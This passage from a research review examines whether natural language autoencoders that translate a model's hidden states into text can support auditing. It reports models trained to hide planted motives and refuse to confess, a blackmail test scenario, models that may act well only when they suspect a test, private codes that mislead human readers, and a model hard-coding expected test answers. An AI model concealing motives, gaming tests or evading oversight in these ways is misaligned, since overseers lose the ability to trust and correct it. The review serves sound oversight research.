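If the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05, the reconstruction depends on that claim. Dingeto calls such a claim "grounded", but it can still be false.

#### A worked example

Some of Dingeto's tests used short artificial stories, where the right answers are known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Dingeto recorded the hidden state of a small language model at that point, before the part about what Mia did next and what she found. According to the verbalizer's description, Mia was at the market with a mirror, and she later painted and found a shell.

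The score was 0.94, although the only correct detail is Mia's name. Flipping "market" to another place lowered the score to about 0.84, a drop of 0.10. The results for all five details were:

| Detail | True? | Drop when flipped | Does reconstruction depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| shell | No | 0.00 | No |

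Anyone who judged the details by the size of the drop would reject the one true detail and accept three false ones. The largest drop came from "paint", which describes something that hadn't happened yet when Dingeto recorded the state. The word must have helped the reconstructor in some way unrelated to painting.

#### Results for a released autoencoder

Dingeto also applied the test to the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. Its descriptions averaged a high score of 0.84, but reconstruction depended on only about 32 of 1,517 specific claims (2.1%) at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

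Dingeto warns that these figures are too low because the reconstruction score doesn't detect every claim that matters. In a control experiment, it detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 7.5% (2.1% divided by 0.28), though this is a rough estimate because topics and details may behave differently. Descriptions also repeat facts, so flipping one mention may have little effect while another remains.

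The wording of the edits also affects the results. Dingeto earlier used a language model that often changed more than the intended claim when writing the edits, which made dependence look about seven times as common. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Changing the whole description gives a clearer picture of what the score does depend on:

| Change to the description | Average score |
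|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

So the reconstructor needs the general meaning of the description but usually not any particular detail. Many of the details may not have been in the hidden state. When Dingeto trained linear probes to read specific facts from a single state, the probes were right only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. A probe's failure doesn't prove that a fact is absent, but the low accuracy suggests that the verbalizer was often supplying missing details rather than misreading ones in the state.

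### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they can also develop a code. In the story about Mia, for example, they could use "mirror" to mean a compass. The description would then identify the state well but mislead any human reader.

Such codes arose in all five of Dingeto's runs with standard training on artificial texts, which covered two kinds of scenario. To check that the codes were private, Dingeto trained a new reconstructor that had never received the verbalizer's descriptions. With this reconstructor, the share of claims about the coded details that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the original reconstructor's output still affected the new one's, which suggests that the drop did not happen just because the new reconstructor was worse.

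Researchers haven't found codes like this in released autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured a small loss after paraphrasing or translating descriptions, and it didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's states. Rewriting a description typically moved the rebuilt state 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation did. Shuffling the original words moved it 15.2% as far.

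A code that gives ordinary words new meanings should be much harder to establish in the released autoencoders than in Dingeto's experiment. Dingeto's stories used fixed templates and small vocabularies, such as 12 possible objects, so a pair of models needed only a few shared substitutions. The released autoencoders write open-ended English, and their training penalises text that moves too far from the style they started with.

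But the paraphrase tests can't rule out every code. If "mirror" stands for a compass, then "looking glass" or the French "miroir" might work just as well. Paraphrasing detects codes that depend on unusual wording, but not codes that use false statements in ordinary language. The false descriptions in Zhang and Turner's experiment may have worked partly this way.

An independent reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor was given descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The switch removed roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, so most of the information seems to be in a form that other models can use. The loss could come partly from private conventions and partly from differences between the target models.

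There is therefore fairly good evidence that the released autoencoders don't rely heavily on strange wording, but the evidence is weaker on whether their false claims carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would lead the autoencoders to use unreadable codes.

### Identifying the state but not the false claim

Denamganaï separates two tasks that a good description might support. One is identification, which means working out which hidden state a description belongs to, and the other is discrimination, which means telling a true description of a state from a false one. Someone overseeing a model usually knows which state they are looking at, so they need discrimination. Training rewards only identification, because the reconstructor never has to choose between two descriptions of the same state.

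To compare the two, Denamganaï used the released reconstructor in place of a human overseer. It turned each candidate description into a hidden state and picked the candidate whose state was closest to the real one. The reconstructor therefore had a big advantage over a person, who couldn't make that comparison.

The identification test compared each original description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The original won all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations. The discrimination test compared the original with copies in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a legal question. The original won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points across 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance.

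The size of the changes explains why. The reconstructor's output was typically about 22 degrees away from the real state. These changes increased the error by the following amounts on average:

- A false claim in otherwise identical words: 0.06 degrees.
- A light paraphrase that kept every claim: 1.78 degrees.
- A description of another conversation: 23.86 degrees.

Rewording a description without changing its meaning therefore did about 30 times as much damage as making one of its claims false.

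The 60.2% is harder to interpret than these angles, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that over 90% of the claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, although they used different texts. If the original claims were often false in Denamganaï's texts too, many comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. A better test would include only claims that someone had first checked against the conversation.

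There may still be a weak preference for the original claims. When Denamganaï swapped single words without making sure that the meaning changed, the original won 48% to 51% of the time. But the difference is uncertain and much too small to be useful for checking an individual claim.

### Can different training fix the problem?

Rewarding claims that a judge can verify makes descriptions more accurate about the text, but it can also make them vague. Lek and colleagues instead change the reconstruction task, noting that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward a true and useful claim.

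Suppose hidden states are arrows of length 1 that are equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "the arrow is horizontal" rules out half of them. But the reconstructor has to output a single arrow, and left and right average out to zero. With arrows of length 1, the lowest possible average squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the states that fit the description. This average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the best possible error is 2 in both cases, and training has no reason to favour the more informative description.

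Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the state, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points halfway between up and right, the description "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original arrow pointed right. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that make the noise easier to remove.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
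|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative on most tests. This is an improvement, but most claims still lack support. Flow-NLA also rewards whatever helps to rebuild the state, so a false claim can still earn a reward if it helps. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the training runs may account for part of the improvement.

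#### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction. The verbalizer learned to raise the reward by restructuring its sentences, but the claim-flipping results didn't improve. Training the target model to keep its hidden states close to their reconstructions was worse because it erased information that probes could previously detect.

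The method that worked, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. During training, small linear classifiers try to read these facts from a hidden state, and the target model learns to minimise

prediction loss + w × classifier loss

The first term is the model's ordinary error in predicting text, and w sets how much the readability of the chosen facts matters. The correct labels come from the text, so the model can't make the classifiers succeed by developing a shared code with a verbalizer.

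With the artificial stories, this had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. New verbalizers trained on its hidden states described the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. For Mia's story, the description now correctly mentioned the forest and the compass, and flipping either one lowered the score by about 0.3. The description still got her final discovery wrong, since the story hadn't reached that point, but flipping that detail didn't affect the score.

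The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to track which ones had appeared recently. A verbalizer's claims that one of these words had appeared were right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. New probes read the same information much more reliably, so checking the verbalizer's claims against a probe is safer than trusting its text.

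Dingeto also tested an attack that replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word keeps the reconstruction score highest. This avoided about 87% of the loss in score that a random false word caused. The RECAP probes still separated true words from false ones with a score of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the ordinary model scored 0.51.

This protection covers only the facts that developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one. When training continued without the classifiers, the chosen facts became much harder to read within 250 steps, so developers would have to keep using the classifiers. Dingeto's largest RECAP model has only 160 million parameters. The method also requires correct labels, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for a model's undisclosed goals.

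## Do translations of activations explain why a model acted as it did?

Auditors most want a verbalizer to reveal a model's suspicions and intentions, but nobody has correct labels for these. Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to examine new models before release, with some success. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, descriptions of the model's hidden states mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that hinted at it. Across five conversations, each with a different reply language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they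 later found such examples.

Here the descriptions led the researchers to a cause they could confirm by other means. A description is harder to judge when the supposed cause exists only inside the model.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers often test models in invented scenarios. In one of Anthropic's, a model learns that an engineer will soon retire it and that he is having an affair, to test whether it will resort to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing about the scenario being fake, but a description of one of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If models behave well only when they recognise a test, their test results are poor evidence of how they will behave in real use.

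To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They flagged the response if a grader judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should.

According to Anthropic's summary, translations suggested that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on 16% of tests for destructive actions such as deleting important files, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In 7 of the 16 tests, translations suggested this suspicion more than 5% of the time, even though the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

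They also changed the hidden states directly. To get a direction, they took the difference between the states for a prompt announcing a test and those for a similar prompt without the announcement. Adding this direction raised the share of flagged responses on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

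The percentages mean little on their own. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of a flagged description, about 26% of responses would have at least one among their 50 descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure also missed suspicions that the model put in writing in the blackmail test. The written responses mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens right beside those remarks gave no sign that the model suspected one.

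Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection. The experiments show that some state differs between tests and real use, but this state could represent an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that the situation is a test. Similarly, a student revising with old exam papers can recognise an exam question without believing that they are in an exam. Some of the flagged descriptions fit this reading well, such as "Consistent with swebench task format".

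Adding a direction taken from a prompt about testing to the hidden states would probably make a verbalizer write about tests regardless of what they originally contained. Subtracting the direction is more informative, because the drop suggests that the original states already contained something similar. But all three experiments measure the descriptions, not the model's decisions. To show that Opus 4.6 refrained from blackmail *because* it suspected a test, researchers would have to weaken that suspicion and see whether the model then chose blackmail.

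### Finding a planted motive

In auditing exercises, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and then see whether an investigator can find it, so the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

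An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd habits, which was to exploit known flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the early data, because a search for "reward model" quickly turned up the invented paper. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

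Two details weaken this result. The autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned about the invented paper too. Its mention of the Oxford study beside a chocolate recipe may therefore come from its own weights. That still helps an auditor, but is weaker evidence that the target's hidden state contained the study when it wrote the recipe.

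In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases, though not natural language autoencoders. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

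The best tools did not read or change the target's hidden states. In one, another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed hidden states, including activation oracles, had mixed results. On models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference if it had learned from example conversations. After the stronger kind of training, they lowered success by about four percentage points.

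In one case, the model was sceptical of AI regulation. Agents with an activation oracle discovered this in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for agents with chat alone and 15 of 16 for agents with the varied openings.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Features of its hidden states indicated competitive programming, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An audit can therefore fail because the investigator doesn't follow up on useful evidence from the tool.

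### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors will usually want to explain behaviour that no researcher put there. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to collect such cases. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
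3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

CHIVE found Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function, which nearly disappeared when the agent renamed "max" and "min". The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits the agent had selected as worth testing.

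Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also query a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into labelled features. A tool that reveals why the model behaved as it did should improve these predictions. The table gives scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5.

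| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more queries made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

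Opus did take the tools' output into account, sometimes with good results. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that chatbots must reply in natural language. No description mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. It was right to, because the reminder had no effect.

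In another case, the user hadn't named a streaming channel and Gemma filled in "xqc", the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus became less confident that changing the default would matter, but changing it stopped the behaviour.

Overall, the natural language autoencoder made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

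The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, Opus received an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token, not just those Opus had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what Opus could already get from the conversation, and adding them to its predictions changed the score by 0.001.

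Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so predicting its effect has no practical use in itself. Karvonen and colleagues use these predictions as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion affected a decision. The stand-in is imperfect because the causes in CHIVE are mostly visible in the prompt, which gives the text-only predictor a good chance of finding them. The highest possible score is also unclear, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

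#### Are the descriptions better at suggesting causes?

One defence of verbalizers is that they are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder was needed to suggest the explanations in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the replies in the wrong language, Opus 4.1 did so in all ten.

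This makes the language case less impressive, because a capable model might have suggested faulty training data anyway. However, the researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, and their choice of details may have made the causes easier to guess.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. At the end of a conversation, the model was asked a yes-or-no question about whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

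They then tested both models on a kind of case the training hadn't targeted, in which a user gives an opinion before asking for a verdict on a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, gave it in 67% and 12%, respectively. The larger Qwen model never said before training that the opinion mattered, and afterward it recognised only 11% of the cases where it did.

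Both models also improved on new claims from CHIVE, including claims about conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, and came close to Opus 4.8's scores. The improvement was much broader than that from earlier training on planted hints.

But the models don't seem to have used privileged information. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then on identical claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found a clear advantage for self-prediction when it tested the same two models with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the questions are so varied.

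Training on full explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no answers. The smaller model got no better at identifying the effect of hints. On CHIVE's cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Mathematics in a single forward pass

Verbalizers should be more informative when the text doesn't show the reasons for an answer, as when a model solves a problem without writing any steps. In 2026, researchers gave open models about 900 competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. They then generated a description of the hidden state at the last token before each answer. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly.

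| What the description contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hints of relevant steps, before a correct answer | 76% | 60% |
| Something like a coherent solution, before a correct answer | 16% | 16% |
| Hints of relevant steps, before a wrong answer | 14% | 21% |
| Something like a coherent solution, before a wrong answer | 1 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

One of the best descriptions, for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7, and the answer, 2.

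This could be a record of Gemma's calculation, or the verbalizer might have recovered the problem and the answer from the hidden state and filled in likely steps between them. The second explanation would help explain the difference between the rows, because inventing steps that lead to a correct answer is easier than inventing steps that lead to a wrong one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten typically allowed the reconstructor to rebuild the state about as accurately as the real description did.

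The autoencoders also did not capture small details reliably. When the researchers changed only the price in a problem about cans of soup, always guessing the average hidden state gave a smaller error than any of the three autoencoders did.

The most promising explanation of a mistake concerned a problem in which Gemma had to find the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest one. The researchers removed this idea from the description and pushed Gemma's hidden state in the corresponding direction, and Gemma then gave the correct answer.

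Across 65 promising cases, pushes based on the matching description corrected 11 answers, and pushes taken from a different problem corrected 10. The corrections are therefore weak causal evidence, because disturbing the state may often be enough to change a wrong answer.

These results may reflect the models more than the method. Over the whole set, Gemma answered only 15% of problems correctly and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses with no hidden steps to report.

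### Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read

To find a planted secret word, an auditor can look for anything in a description that the prompt doesn't account for. This strategy fails with natural behaviour of the kind CHIVE finds. The names "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so a description that mentions them doesn't look unusual.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily activation oracles find it. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily the oracles found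 that quirk would therefore come mostly from how the model had learned it.

Most auditing exercises plant a quirk by giving a finished model extra training on it. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident, it was usually among the hardest to find. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers: activation oracles revealed them in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly. The researchers suggest that the artificial style of the usual training data may leave its own trace, which a model doesn't pick up from another model's ordinary answers.

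Mixing in unrelated training data, a common way to make such tests more realistic, had no consistent effect. In two of eight comparisons it made the quirk harder to find, in two it made it easier, and in four it made little difference. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before the training, which auditors often won't have.

These experiments used tiny models and no natural language autoencoders, but they give good reason not to assume that success with one planted behaviour will carry over to others. Even with more realistic planting, auditing exercises would differ from CHIVE. The goal of an auditing exercise is to find what is unusual about a model, so naming the secret word is enough. CHIVE tests whether an explanation identifies which part of a prompt caused a particular response, and a description can mention that part without showing that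 it was the cause.

### Why do the descriptions leave out causes?

The cause may not be in the hidden state at all. The miniature chess program from earlier had the state (3, 1), for three attackers and an exposed king, and attacked because its score, 2a + 0b, was above 5. A second program could have the same state but use the score 0a + 6b. It would also attack, but because of the exposed king. Since the two programs differ only in their formulas, even a perfect description of (3, 1) couldn't reveal which number caused the attack.

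In a real network, too, the weights determine what later layers do with a state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes what a state contains at one point, not the algorithm the model runs. Later states may preserve more evidence of the cause, but Bazzani and Mossing's poor results with misplaced hints suggest that they may not preserve much.

Hidden states seem to contain some relevant information that descriptions omit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood asked two small open models survey questions with and without an influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. A simple classifier trained on the words of the autoencoders' descriptions scored up to 0.992 at identifying the model's answer and at least 0.814 at identifying the direction of the influence, where this was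 measurable. It scored only about 0.6 at identifying whether the influence had changed the answer to the suggested option.

On one set of questions, a linear probe on the same hidden states scored 0.765 at detecting whether the answer had changed, while the descriptions scored 0.577. The probe may only have detected that the model was undecided, and so easier to sway, but even that would have been useful to report.

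Another possibility is that training doesn't reward the verbalizer for stating causes. Sood added to each description a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. The reconstructor did no better with that sentence than with one claiming the opposite, so including the truth would not have increased the verbalizer's reward. The test is insensitive, because most single claims barely affect a reconstructor's output. But for the same reason, ordinary training is unlikely to reward correct statements about causes.

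All of this fits the 0.6% figure from CHIVE. The verbalizers learned to describe what a state contains, and a list of contents doesn't explain an action even if it includes the cause. It is still unclear whether better training could fix this. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target has the target's weights, so it might be able to learn how the target uses a state as well as what the state contains.

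Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the existing tools on CHIVE's data. The right baseline would be a model trained on the same claims but given only the text of the conversations. If the verbalizer predicted the effects of new edits better than this baseline, the hidden states must contain usable information about causes that current descriptions leave out. If it did no better, the missing reward would probably not be the main problem, and researchers would have more reason to look for causes in the weights.
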